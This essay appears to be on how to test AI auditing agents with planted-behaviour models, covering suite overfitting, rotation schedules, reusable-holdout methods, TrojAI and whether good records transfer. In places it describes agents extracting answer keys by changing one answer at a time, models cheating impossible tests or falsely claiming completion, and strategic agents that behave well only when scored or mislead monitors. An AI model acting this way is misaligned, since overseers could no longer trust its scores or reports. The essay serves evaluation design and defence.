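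The order of the models hardly changed on the new images, and each additional point on the old ImageNet test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. If researchers had been overfitting their models to the old images, the newest models should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues therefore attribute most of the drop to a distribution gap, meaning that the new images were slightly harder, and not to an adaptivity gap, the inflation that comes from tuning models to a particular test.

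*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) reached a similar conclusion from 120 Kaggle competitions. Contestants see their scores on one part of the test data while they work, and their scores on another part decide the winner. The two scores agreed closely, and even among the top entries any overfitting was typically less than one percentage point. The survey *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) also found that the two scores generally move together, though with considerable variance.

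These results come from human researchers, but *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) repeated the test with agents running on Claude Opus. The agents developed models for eight tasks, including image recognition and language modelling, over up to several hundred rounds. When the agents saw only their scores, their results on the test they were using stayed close to their results on a hidden test throughout.

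Bertran and colleagues think this is because good methods can be described briefly. They had each method summarized in at most 32 tokens and gave the summary to a fresh agent that had never seen the test. The agent came within 5% of the original result, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases. A 32-token summary can't hold the peculiarities of thousands of test questions, so the improvement must have come mostly from the method.

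### Why planted suites may age faster

The reassuring results depend on large tests. Bertran and colleagues give a formula for how far an agent's score can be from the truth when the agent learns only whether each attempt beat its previous best. With 5,000 test items, 50 attempts and seven improvements, the guaranteed margin is about 4.7 points. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, so with 50 planted models it would be 47 points. A guarantee that wide is almost useless, although actual errors are usually much smaller than the guaranteed margin.

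Roelofs and colleagues treat two of the Kaggle competitions where the scores diverged as outliers because their tests were effectively very small. One had only 90 items in its public test. The other had about 4,000, but they were brain recordings from just seven people. Planted suites have the same problem when hundreds of runs cover only 14 behaviours.

An agent can also use feedback in ways that human contestants rarely do. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) describes a contestant who repeatedly submits random answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions, keeps the submissions that score slightly above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. Within 1,000 submissions, the score climbs to 80% without any skill, whereas the best single random submission would score about 55%. The April agents changed one answer at a time, a more direct method that would reveal the whole answer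 key to an agent with enough submissions.

Agents' instructions and their access to test data seem to make a large difference. Bertran and colleagues also told their agents to maximize the score at all costs and let them see the test data, in several cases after making it easier to exploit. The score was then more than 10% better than the result on hidden data at 38 of 102 checkpoints. A fresh agent given a short summary could not reproduce any of those 38 results, which gives testers another way to spot this kind of overfitting. But the April agents extracted some of the correct labels through the scores without having seen them.

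Other research agents have shown a gap under more ordinary conditions. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites earlier experiments in Kaggle-style competitions where agents chose their final entries by their own validation scores. Choosing by the true test scores instead would have raised the share of entries that won medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. That difference somewhat overstates the problem, since choosing by test scores also benefits from luck on the test. The researchers blame both the reuse of validation data and agents gaming their self-reported scores.

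Even if planted suites turned out to be as robust as ImageNet, that robustness would mainly help a laboratory decide which of two agents is better. A laboratory deciding how far to trust an agent needs the score itself to be right. On the new ImageNet test, the best of the older models kept roughly its place in the ranking, but its accuracy fell from 83% to 72%, even though Recht and colleagues had copied the original process as faithfully as they could. Testers who plant faults cannot copy the process that produces natural faults, because nobody knows it well enough.

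## Replacing the planted models on a schedule

Testers can retire planted models after a set period and test the agent on unseen ones, so that reuse doesn't inflate its score. If the agent does much worse on the new models than on the old ones, its old score probably overstated its skill. If it does equally well, reuse probably hasn't inflated the score, though both scores may still overstate how well it would do on natural faults.

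The procedure has seven steps:

1. Choose planters who are independent of the agent and its developers.
2. Draw the behaviours and the planting methods separately.
3. Check each plant and add clean models.
4. Fix the answers and scoring rules, and seal them.
5. Test the agent, giving its developers as little feedback as they can work with.
6. Compare its scores on old and fresh plants.
7. Retire the used models and publish them.

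### Making a batch

If the people who tune the agent also plant the faults, the same ideas about what a fault looks like will shape both the agent and the faults. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the US government's TrojAI programme separated the two jobs. Contracted research teams built programs to detect trojans, which are planted behaviours with a secret trigger. A separate team at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) planted the trojans and ran the tests.

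An outside team costs more than an in-house one, and the laboratory has to give it access to the model. Language models can suggest behaviours and write training material cheaply, but a model related to the agent may suggest the same faults that the agent looks for. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues had a version of Claude Sonnet act out the planted behaviours and ran their investigating agent on a related model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It is unclear whether this made the behaviours easier to find, but a laboratory can reduce the risk by having another developer's model write the material.

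The planters should list behaviours and planting methods separately, then pair them at random. If they made all the new planted models with a new method that leaves fainter traces, the agent's score would fall even if reusing the old models had done no harm. With four methods and 20 models, they should use each method for five models, and the old set needs the same proportions. Some random pairings will fail because not every method can instil every behaviour, so the planters need spare pairings.

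Planters may need to make many more models than they use. If only 7 models in 13 pass the check, as Kane and colleagues found, planters would have to make about 37 to get 20 usable ones. TrojAI used 19,264 models in its rounds and left out another 28,235 that were either not accurate enough or not needed.

Whoever plants a behaviour in a model should also test the model without the trigger. For example, if a model has a planted bias that makes it recommend lower doses for Asian patients, it should not recommend lower doses for other patients too. Wang and colleagues recommend this comparison, along with checks that the model is otherwise normal. All 11 earlier projects they reviewed had measured how often the planted behaviour appeared, but none had fully reported whether the models could still hold an ordinary conversation.

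About half of TrojAI's models were clean. That proportion is also sensible for testing an agent, because false alarms need measuring as much as recall does. The drawback is that half of the audits are then run on models with nothing to find.

### Sealing the answers and limiting feedback

Before the agent sees any model, the testers write down the answer key, the rule for marking a guess and the grounds for throwing out a defective plant. Someone outside the team can keep a copy, or the testers can publish a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the contents. Sealing the file this way takes almost no effort, but testers who later find a mistake in the key can correct it only under the rules they wrote in advance.

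The sealed batch should exclude any model that developers used while building the agent's tools, because the batch is meant to test how the agent will do on an unfamiliar model. Sheshadri and colleagues set aside 12 of their 56 models for designing tools, but their published averages cover all 56, including those 12.

Testers then have to decide how much to tell the developers after each test. If they mark each of 20 plants right or wrong, they reveal 20 yes-or-no facts about the agent's answers. A total score has 21 possible values, so it gives about as much information as four to five such facts, and "pass" or "fail" gives as much as one. Less feedback protects the plants for longer but makes it harder for developers to see what needs improving. Developers can get detailed feedback from retired models instead.

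TrojAI allowed each team to submit a detector roughly every 12 hours. The detectors ran on NIST's machines with the network disconnected, so they could not send anything out. This isolation is much harder to arrange for an agent that runs on a commercial model, because every step of the audit passes through the developer's servers. Unless the developer can guarantee that no transcript will reach its staff or its training data, testers should treat a planted model as no longer secret after one audit.

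### Keeping old plants for comparison

An agent might do worse on fresh planted models simply because they are harder. The best way to rule this out is to make a double batch and split it at random. Developers get scores on one half, the working plants, while the other half stays sealed. The two halves are equally hard on average, so a later gap in scores must come from exposure or chance. The drawback is that the laboratory has to make twice as many plants.

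An easier check is to run a reference agent that has never had access to the old plants on both the old and fresh sets. Suppose the tuned agent's recall falls from 80% on old plants to 60% on fresh ones, while the reference agent's falls from 55% to 45%. About half of the tuned agent's 20-point drop probably reflects harder plants. This estimate is noisy because it combines the errors of four scores.

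After the comparison, the testers should publish the used models with their answer keys. Other researchers can then develop tools on them and check the testers' work. TrojAI released its training models for this reason. An agent trained after the models are published can't be reliably scored on them, so testers may want to hold back a few models for later comparisons.

### How many plants a comparison needs

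To compare recall *p*₁ on old plants with recall *p*₂ on fresh ones, testers need approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

plants in each group. The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a gap that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting one that does.

| True recall on old plants | True recall on fresh plants | Plants needed in each group |
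|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 36 |
| 80% | 60% | 79 |
| 80% | 70% | 290 |

To detect a drop from 80% to 60%, a laboratory needs about 80 old plants and 80 fresh ones. With only 20 fresh plants, the standard error of a 60% score is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 20), or about 11 points. A comparison of 20 old and 20 fresh plants would miss a true 20-point gap about 70% of the time.

Extra old plants help a little if they already exist. With 200 of them, the laboratory would need only 56 fresh ones, but it would need at least 47 no matter how many old ones it had.

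The formula also assumes that the results are independent, so each plant should have its own behaviour where possible. Suppose 80 plants cover only 20 behaviours, four plants each, and results for the same behaviour have a correlation of 0.5. The 80 plants then provide about as much information as 32 independent ones (80 / (1 + 3 × 0.5)).

### One year's schedule

Suppose a laboratory made 160 plants last year and split them at random into 80 working plants and 80 sealed ones. Its developers spent the year tuning an agent on the working plants, and nobody has opened the sealed ones. Each quarter of this year, the testers run the agent once on 20 working plants, 20 sealed plants and 20 clean models. The developers have meanwhile moved on to the next batch.

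| Quarter | Working plants found | Sealed plants found | Gap so far | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 15 points | −10 to 40 |
| 2 | 15 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 15 points | −4 to 34 |
| 3 | 16 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 18 points | 2 to 34 |
| 4 | 16 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 20 points | 6 to 34 |

By the end of the year, the agent has found 64 of the 80 working plants (80%) and 48 of the 80 sealed ones (60%). The interval for the difference already excludes zero in the third quarter, but the testers should wait for the full year before drawing a conclusion. If they checked every quarter and declared a gap the first time the interval excluded zero, their chance of a false conclusion would rise from 5% to about 13%.

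With 80 plants in each group, chance alone will rarely produce a gap of more than about 14 points. A reasonable rule, fixed in advance, is to discard the old results if the gap is at least that large. In this example, the agent's recorded recall falls from 80% to 60%. If the gap is smaller, the testers can pool the two groups, which lowers the recorded recall by half the gap, so scores of 80% and 72% would become 76%. A laboratory that can't accept even a slight overestimate should use the sealed score alone. If the agent does better on the sealed plants, the difference is probably luck and is no reason to raise its recorded recall.

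The effect on credit depends on what the agent claims. Suppose the agent raised a false alarm on 8 of the 80 clean models, or 10%, and that half of the models it will examine have a plant. To keep the calculation simple, we assume that when a plant is present, the agent either names the right behaviour or reports nothing.

| Conclusion about the next model | Chance it is right with 80% recall | Chance it is right with 60% recall |
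|---|---|---|
| The agent reports a planted behaviour | 89% | 86% |
| The agent reports no planted behaviour | 82% | 69% |

The laboratory can trust the agent's positive findings almost as much as before. It should be much more cautious when the agent finds nothing, because the agent now misses 40 out of 100 plants instead of 20. If the laboratory used to send one in four apparently clean models for a second audit, and that audit caught every plant it examined, 15 of every 100 plants escaped both audits. To keep the number at 15, the laboratory would now have to send five in eight.

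This schedule requires 160 usable planted models a year, which would take nearly 300 attempts if only 7 in 13 pass the check. It also requires 80 clean models and 240 official audits.

### Guarding one hidden set

A laboratory that can't make that many plants could keep a single hidden set and control what developers learn from it. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed a way to do this called the reusable holdout. It needs an open set, which developers can study freely, and a hidden set. Their main algorithm, Thresholdout, works as follows:

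1. The algorithm scores each new version of the agent on both sets.
2. If the scores differ by less than a threshold, which the algorithm varies slightly at random, it returns the open score. The developers learn only that the hidden score is close.
3. If the scores differ by more, it returns the hidden score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

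Suppose developers see the hidden-set score, with noise added, only when it differs from the open-set score by more than about 5 points. Otherwise, they see the open-set score. A version that scores 84% on the open set and 81% on the hidden set is reported as 84%. The next version scores 95% and 80%, so the developers receive a figure such as 79% and learn that their improvement was mostly overfitting. The noise hides the contribution of any single item, so developers can't work out the answers one by one.

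Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of questions the holdout can answer grows exponentially with its size, as long as few of them reveal overfitting. But the proof requires far more items than anyone could plant. Suppose developers ask 50 questions, with a budget of five that reveal overfitting, and want every answer to be within 10 points of the truth with 95% probability. The proof's formula then requires a hidden set of about 6.4 million items. If they had chosen all 50 questions in advance, about 380 would be enough. The proof covers the worst case, so a much smaller set may work well in practice, but without the guarantee.

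Dwork and colleagues also describe a simpler method, SparseValidate, which answers only yes or no and stops after a set number of warnings. With 20 questions and a limit of two warnings, it can give at most 211 different sequences of answers. The chance of being misled is therefore at most 211 times the chance for a single question chosen in advance. With 80 plants, the chance that measured recall is off by 20 points or more is at most 0.33% for one such question. Multiplying by 211 gives a bound of 70%, so this guarantee is also of little use for a set of 80 plants.

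*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a leaderboard for machine-learning competitions that limits feedback in a different way. The leaderboard publishes a new score only if it beats the participant's best published score by a set margin, and rounds it to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise it repeats the best published score. With a margin of 10 points, an agent that scores 70%, 74% and 83% in turn would see 70%, 70% and 80%.

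This would block the trick of changing one answer at a time, used in Anthropic's April 2026 project. In a set of 50 plants, each answer is worth 2 points, so a single change wouldn't visibly affect the score unless the agent's score was already at the edge of the next step.

Blum and Hardt proved that the Ladder's error grows very slowly with the number of submissions. When they attacked both the Ladder and the usual method of publishing every score, the usual method quickly became inaccurate, while the Ladder's scores were only slightly biased. On submissions from a real Kaggle competition, the Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle had. That competition had little overfitting, so the result mainly shows that the Ladder doesn't distort a ranking that needs little correction.

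A participant with several accounts can weaken this protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* calculates that the number of test items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A laboratory that runs 100 copies of an agent in parallel, with shared notes, should therefore count as one participant with one previous best score.

Both methods assume that the hidden items are a random sample of the cases the score is meant to describe. They can stop developers from learning a particular set of plants, but they can't make those plants resemble natural faults or protect the test once someone leaks the answer key. They are most useful within a rotation, where the laboratory can run the Ladder on its working plants to make them last longer and save the sealed half for the yearly comparison. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) suggests a similar division, in which scientists explore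 one set of data freely and use a protected set to confirm their findings before publication.

### What successive rounds showed in TrojAI

TrojAI began in 2020 and ran 24 rounds of detection tests on models for images, language, game-like tasks and computer security. Each round used a new collection of models. Most rounds had a public training set, a hidden test set that teams could submit to repeatedly, and a separate holdout set that the testers used to check for overfitting.

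In the fourth round, which used image classifiers, many detectors did better on the public models than on the hidden ones. One team's early submissions scored very well on the public set and poorly on both hidden sets, the test set and the holdout. But the teams did not do significantly better on the test set than on the holdout, so repeated submissions had apparently not inflated their scores. Each hidden set had 288 models, many more than most suites of planted language models.

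The detectors had more trouble with models from other rounds. Reese and colleagues report that one team's third-round detectors did well on that round's models but poorly on those from the second and fourth. Another team also did well in the third round. Several of its detectors worked on second-round models too, but none did well on fourth-round models. Its later detectors did better across rounds. They count this as a success for the programme, but still list overfitting to a particular round's features among the programme's constant problems.

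The two results suggest that a laboratory should test the agent on both a sealed half of the same batch, which can show whether developers have learned the particular plants, and a newly designed batch, which can show whether the agent has specialized in the way testers made the old ones. The laboratory should therefore record the agent's score on each new batch before its developers start working on that batch. An agent built on a general language model may adapt better than TrojAI's detectors did, because many of those detectors were small programs trained on the models of a single round.

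TrojAI also shows the effect of excluding weak plants. In a language-model round in April 2024, testers accepted a trojan only if its trigger worked more than 95% of the time. Four teams' detectors perfectly separated planted from clean models on a hidden set of only 12 models. The testers later ran the same detectors on 12 models they had rejected because the triggers worked less often. The results varied widely, and the worst detector did little better than guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, weaker trojans had made much less difference. Testers who exclude weak plants from the main score should keep some of them as a separate group, because an agent's perfect score may be due to the strictness of the check.

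Replacing the planted models does not stop teams from adapting to the scoring rule. TrojAI's original rule penalized confident mistakes very heavily, so teams learned to avoid extreme probabilities and spent a lot of time adjusting the probabilities they reported. The programme eventually switched to a measure of how well a detector ranks planted models above clean ones.

### Planted threats in airport baggage

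Airports have long tested baggage screeners by planting threats. A system called threat image projection inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs into scans of passengers' bags, then records whether the screener notices. Real threats are so rare that screeners would otherwise get almost no feedback. Under EU rules, many airports withdraw screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum until they have retrained and passed a test.

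The screeners do not know which bags contain a planted image. A laboratory could copy this by mixing planted models into the queue of ordinary models that its agent audits. The agent would then have less reason to treat the planted models differently, and the testers would see how it performs in its normal work. The laboratory would have to track the planted models carefully so that nobody released one by mistake.

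At one European airport, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found an average hit rate of 88%. They had 51 professional screeners rate 600 of the images. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, they concluded that 34% of the images looked unrealistic, either because they had visible artifacts or because nobody would hide a weapon that way, as with a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the system had placed the threat among loose items in a tray, and 8% when the threat was inside a bag.

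Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the hit rate probably overstates how often screeners would detect a real threat. They still consider it useful for comparing screeners, because those who do better on the planted images also do better on a separate certification test. A record from planted models could have the same strengths and weaknesses.

US airports also used covert tests. *Airport Passenger Screening* reported that a separate office of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) ran them, and that the TSA treated each result as a "snapshot" rather than a measure of performance. A later report, *Aviation Security*, found that covert tests were still revealing weaknesses at airports of all sizes even after the TSA had introduced threat-image software on its passenger screening machines. A laboratory could likewise combine routine plants, which give a steady score, with an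 occasional surprise test by a different team.

A schedule is also little use if nobody collects the results. GAO, the US government's audit office, found that some airports had not sent complete threat-image results to the national database, which made it harder for the TSA to use them to improve training. The TSA issued new procedures in October 2016.

### What fresh plants leave out

Rotation can reveal that an agent has memorised its old plants. But however often testers change the models, they can plant only faults that somebody has thought of, even if they draw them at random from a list. For example, TrojAI started with triggers that made image classifiers mislabel pictures. By the end, Reese and colleagues were also concerned about hidden triggers that make language models ignore their safety training or write vulnerable code, and they say they did not originally imagine these.

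Testers can widen the list by reserving part of each batch for unfamiliar behaviours. They might base some on recent incidents and ask people who have never seen the earlier lists to suggest others. The agent's recall on these plants, recorded separately, is the closest its record comes to a test on an unexpected fault. If 20 of the 80 sealed plants were of this kind and the agent found 12, its recall on them would be 60%, with a 95% interval of about 39% to 78%. That interval covers chance variation in a small sample, but not the difference between faults new to the agent and faults new to everyone.

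## Whether a good record should count for claims that were never scored

Suppose an agent has correctly named the planted behaviour in 45 of 50 models that its developers had never seen. It then examines an ordinary model and reports that the model has no hidden goal. Researchers disagree about whether the agent's record of detecting planted behaviours should make a reader more confident in its report that nothing is there.

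### The case against transfer

The main argument against transfer began as an argument about training. Developers can't safely train an agent on work that people judge unreliably, because the agent would learn to satisfy the judges. They may instead train it on a related task that is easier to check and hope that the skill carries over to the true task. Bowkis and colleagues call the easier task a training proxy. In one of their examples, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly, and the proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty evaluations.

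Some skill might well carry over to unscored claims, because they also involve predicting how models behave. An agent that predicts evaluation results accurately may have learned what drives that behaviour, but only from the existing evaluations. If models recognise those evaluations and behave well in them, the agent will become very good at predicting results that reveal little about honesty. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that a training proxy is no better than the alignment evaluations it is based on.

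Measuring how much skill carries over from the proxy to the true task requires scoring the agent on the true task, and a developer who could do that would have much less need for a proxy.

The argument applies to a record as well as to training. Naming planted behaviours is the proxy, and judging whether a model has a hidden goal is the true task. Bowkis and colleagues separate three assumptions that a developer makes when relying on a proxy:

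- Doing well on the proxy indicates doing well on the true task.
- This link holds after the move from training to deployment.
- The agent's performance also holds after that move.

They worry less about the last two, partly because developers can keep training an agent on data from deployment. Fresh planted models help test the third assumption by showing whether the agent still does well on models it hasn't seen, but they don't test the first.

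Models have become good at some tasks without clear criteria, such as writing, but this is poor evidence for the view, sometimes held by supporters of transfer, that training on enough checkable tasks will make models good at uncheckable ones too. Bowkis and colleagues argue that people can judge writing fairly well, so developers can train on human feedback directly. Skill at writing may therefore not carry over to work that people judge badly.

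An agent may also behave differently when a task is too hard for it. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own figures for coding tasks that are impossible to complete. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. It may be impossible to show with current methods that a model has no hidden goal, and an agent's record on tasks it can complete is weak evidence of whether it would admit this.

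These are good reasons to doubt that anyone can measure transfer directly, but they don't show that skills fail to transfer. An agent that misses most planted behaviours is very unlikely to be a good judge of hidden goals, so passing the easier test must be some evidence of ability on the harder one. Bowkis and colleagues also leave two ways forward. Researchers could learn enough about how AI systems generalize to predict when a skill will carry over, or they could find better ways to evaluate the true task, such as breaking it into parts that people can judge.

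### The case for conditional transfer

Deferring to AI systems means letting them do nearly all the safety work, including the judgements that people can't check. Supporters usually say the agents must be more capable than the people they replace at everything the work requires, and about as safe as they appear to be. Human researchers also make mistakes and seek approval, so a flawed agent could still be the better choice.

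Developers could test the first condition by working with the agents for months and trying hard to make them fail. They could also remove a year of safety research from an agent's training data and see whether the agent rediscovers the results. The second condition is harder to test. The usual argument is that an agent that behaves well in tests similar to the real work will probably behave well in the work itself, unless it has been faking. A sudden change for the worse would need a cause, such as an outside attacker or deliberate deception by the agent.

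It is reasonable to count a good test record in favour of unscored claims when the tests resemble the work. An agent that has found flattery in many models can probably find it in the next one. But some audits end only when the agent decides there is nothing left to find. The agent then has to judge whether its own search was good enough, which it doesn't have to do in a test that ends when it names a planted behaviour.

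Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026) sets a lower standard for the first agents, which would have to be good enough to help improve their successors but not perfectly aligned or wise. They would need to be corrigible, meaning that they let people correct them, and competent and wise enough to avoid catastrophic choices. Their remaining faults could then shrink from one generation to the next.

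Critics object that if people can't tell good arguments about alignment from bad ones, training on their approval will produce agents that make persuasive arguments. Supporters answer that each generation would have to judge only a slightly stronger one. That answer helps only if the first generation is good enough to start with. The claim that it is good enough is partly an absence claim and partly a generalization claim, so a record of detection claims can't settle it.

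Carlsmith suggests also using evidence about how the work was produced. A reader who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate can check the book itself, which Carlsmith calls output-focused evaluation, or look into how the professors who wrote it work, which Carlsmith calls process-focused evaluation. People rely heavily on process-focused evaluation with colleagues, because they often have good evidence that a colleague is trying to do honest work. They have less such evidence about AI systems.

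Process-focused evaluation of an automated researcher means finding out how it generalizes from work people can check well to work they can't. Carlsmith expects the evidence to come from experiments on AI behaviour and from tools that examine a model's internal workings. One possibility is to train an agent to imitate a trusted researcher so closely that people would also trust it on questions they can't check. He considers it very much an open question whether this would work, but thinks researchers could investigate it by experiment.

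Carlsmith makes the problem easier by asking only for research at the level of the best human experts, since work far beyond that level is much harder to judge. He also expects developers to invest in evaluation for commercial reasons, because the same difficulties arise when they try to automate biology or product design. Besides a good score, his proposal requires separate evidence about why the agent scored well before concluding that its performance will transfer to unscored claims.

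Leike's position depends less on transfer, because people would continue to review the research. In a 2023 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he argued that evaluation is easier than generation for many tasks, including alignment research. In *Alignment is not solved*, he adds that human researchers will be able to understand the work of an agent as capable as they are, because it is in their own field. A laboratory could let its agents try many ideas, then select the most interesting findings and have the agents replicate them many times.

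Replication would work well for an experimental finding because it can reveal a lucky result, although it may repeat the same mistake if every attempt relies on the same assumption. It works less well for the claim that a model has no hidden goal, because ten more searches could all miss one. Leike also acknowledges that current methods will stop working in the same way once models act in ways that people no longer understand. His position is strongest for agents near human level and for claims that people can check by doing more work.

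### An agent that behaves well only where it is scored

A strategic agent could work honestly and carefully whenever it expected to be scored, and mislead people the rest of the time. It would earn an excellent record, and trusting it because of that record would be a serious mistake. Bowkis and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on this possibility, because they assume that the agents are not deliberately sabotaging the research. But the case for conditional transfer requires ruling it out. Carlsmith warns that a scheming agent could distort the evidence from behavioural experiments and perhaps from tools for inspecting its internals.

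To be accurate only on scored claims, the agent would have to know which claims people will score. Testers can make this difficult for detection claims by mixing models with planted faults in with the ordinary models that the agent audits. An agent that hides a fault it has found then risks being caught, because the fault may have been planted. The same risk applies to some false absence claims, since any model might contain a second planted goal.

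This protection fails if the agent can recognise planted models by the traces that planting leaves. It also fails for claims that testers could never mark as wrong, such as a prediction about how a model will behave years after release, because the agent can tell from the wording that they won't be scored.

### A model with three hypotheses

To calculate how much a good record could change a reader's mind, suppose the reader considers three hypotheses about an agent equally likely.

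| Hypothesis | Claims of the planted kinds that are right | Other claims that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled everywhere | 90% | 90% |
| Skilled only on planted kinds | 90% | 50% |
| Unskilled | 50% | 50% |

For simplicity, every claim answers a yes-or-no question, and the true answer is "yes" half the time. An agent that guesses is therefore right 50% of the time. (If hidden goals were rare, an agent could be right nearly always by reporting that every model was free of them, without having any skill.)

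Before seeing a record, the reader puts the probability that the agent is right about an unscored claim of another kind at (90% + 50% + 50%) / 3, or about 63%.

The agent now gets 45 of 50 scored claims right. By Bayes' rule, the reader multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by how likely that hypothesis made the result, then rescales the three numbers so that they add up to 1. For an agent that is right with probability *p*, the likelihood of 45 right answers and 5 wrong ones is proportional to

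*p*⁴⁵ × (1 − *p*)⁵.

This is about 98 million times larger for *p* = 0.9 than for *p* = 0.5. That difference practically eliminates the unskilled hypothesis and raises the probability of the other two to 50% each. The expected reliability on unscored claims becomes (90% + 50%) / 2, or 70%.

| Record on planted kinds | Skilled everywhere | Skilled only on planted kinds | Unskilled | Expected reliability on unscored claims |
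|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% | 33% | 63% |
| 9 of 10 | 49% | 49% | 1% | 70% |
| 45 of 50 | 50% | 50% | Almost 0% | 70% |
| 450 of 500 | 50% | 50% | Almost 0% | 70% |

Nearly all of the increase comes from the first ten scored claims. The next 490 add almost nothing, because the agent is expected to be right on 90% of planted cases under both remaining hypotheses, so no result on a planted case can favour one over the other.

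The larger record is still useful for claims like those already scored. If the agent gets 45 out of 50 right, the 95% interval for its reliability on such claims is 79% to 96%, and with 450 out of 500 it narrows to 87% to 92%. A laboratory that spends a year extending its record learns a good deal about how the agent handles planted behaviours, but the larger record may mislead it into thinking it has also learned about hidden goals.

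The 70% limit comes from the reader's initial odds between the two kinds of skilled agent. If *a* is the initial probability that the agent is skilled everywhere and *b* the probability that it is skilled only on planted kinds, then a long, good record brings the expected reliability on unscored claims to

50% + 40% × *a* / (*a* + *b*).

The limit is 80% if the reader initially considers general skill three times as likely as narrow skill. It is 60% if they consider narrow skill three times as likely, and 54% if they consider it nine times as likely. Much of the disagreement about transfer is about these starting odds, so longer records of the same kind won't resolve it.

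People can estimate such odds better for a human researcher, because they have known many other researchers and have seen how often someone who is good at one part of the work is good at another. Nobody has comparable experience with automated researchers, and the pattern may change with each new model.

The estimate falls further if the agent might be strategic. Suppose that, under the second hypothesis, the agent is right on 90% of scored claims but deliberately misleads people on the rest, so that only 10% of those are right. The expected reliability on unscored claims is then 50% both before and after seeing the record. A good record rules out incompetence but not deception, because an agent has to be competent to deceive people well.

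The increase from 63% to 70% justifies slightly more confidence in an unscored claim. Even with that increase, the reader should check just as much, because three claims in ten would still be wrong and the record doesn't show which ones.

### Evidence that would move the estimate

The two remaining hypotheses make different predictions about claims that are unlike the plants but have known answers. Each correct answer on such a claim multiplies the odds of general skill by 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8, and each mistake multiplies them by 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. The next table starts from even odds because a long record on planted models leaves the two hypotheses equally likely.

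| Right answers on ten unfamiliar claims | Probability that the agent is skilled everywhere | Expected reliability on unscored claims |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 98% | 89% |
| 8 | 82% | 83% |
| 7 | 33% | 63% |
| 5 | 1% | 50% |

Ten well-chosen claims can therefore change the estimate far more than 450 extra planted cases. A score of seven out of ten lowers the estimate, because an agent with 90% reliability gets exactly seven right only about 6% of the time, while a guesser does so about 12% of the time. An agent might also have a middling level of skill, in which case the test would need more claims. If the agent is right on 90% of unfamiliar claims, reaching 20 to 1 odds against guessing takes about eight claims on average. If it is right on 70%, and the reader is comparing that rate with 50%, reaching those odds takes about 36.

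Suitable claims can come from several places. Some faults turn up that nobody planted, as one did in AuditBench. A laboratory can record an agent's predictions about the next model and score them once that model exists. It can also use finished research that the agent doesn't know about. Bowkis and colleagues suggest running such tests on weaker models whose training data ends earlier, because more research has been completed since then. They also propose giving an agent the notes, code and meeting records from partway through a finished project and comparing how well it continues the work with how well people do.

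These tests cannot distinguish general skill from a fourth hypothesis, under which the agent is right on 90% of all claims that anyone can score, however unfamiliar, and on 50% of the rest. If all four hypotheses start out equally likely, the expected reliability on claims that nobody can score is 60%. It rises to 63% after a long record on planted models, and to 70% after nine right answers on ten unfamiliar claims. It then stops rising, because general skill and the fourth hypothesis make the same predictions about every claim with a known answer.

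Only evidence about how the agent reaches its conclusions can distinguish between those two. A laboratory could examine how the agent found the planted behaviours. If it relied on traces of the planting, its success would be weak evidence about its other work. If it proposed several explanations, tested each against a control and stopped only when the evidence was good, it might do the same for claims that were not scored. Suppose the findings of this examination are three times as likely under general skill as under the fourth hypothesis. The 70% then rises to 80%.

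The factor of three is a judgement that nobody can score. The examination may also rely on the agent's written reasoning, which misled one of Anthropic's monitors in the incidents it assessed. A reader can reasonably raise the estimate because of process evidence, but should say how much of the increase depends on it.

### Agreement with expert judgement in TASTE

One way to look for transfer is to take models that do well on scored research and test them on a task closer to research judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer.

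The study began with 93 proposals written for Anthropic's research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out what questions might have motivated them, then wrote 135 new proposals in response to a final set of 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety rated the new proposals from 1 to 5. For each question, four of the researchers rated the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

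The benchmark keeps 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. In each pair, one researcher was strongly confident about both ratings and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. That researcher's preference counts as the correct answer. To estimate how well an expert would do, Baig and colleagues compared these answers with the scores of researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion.

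| Judge | Agreement with the answer key |
|---|---|
| Experienced researchers | 77% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60% |
| Other models, including Claude Opus 4.8 | Near chance (50%) |

Agents running on Opus 4.8 outscored the human ideas in the study by Chen and colleagues, but the model shows no clear ability to predict which research proposals experts will prefer. Opus 4.6, which powered the agents in Anthropic's April project, also scored near chance at this.

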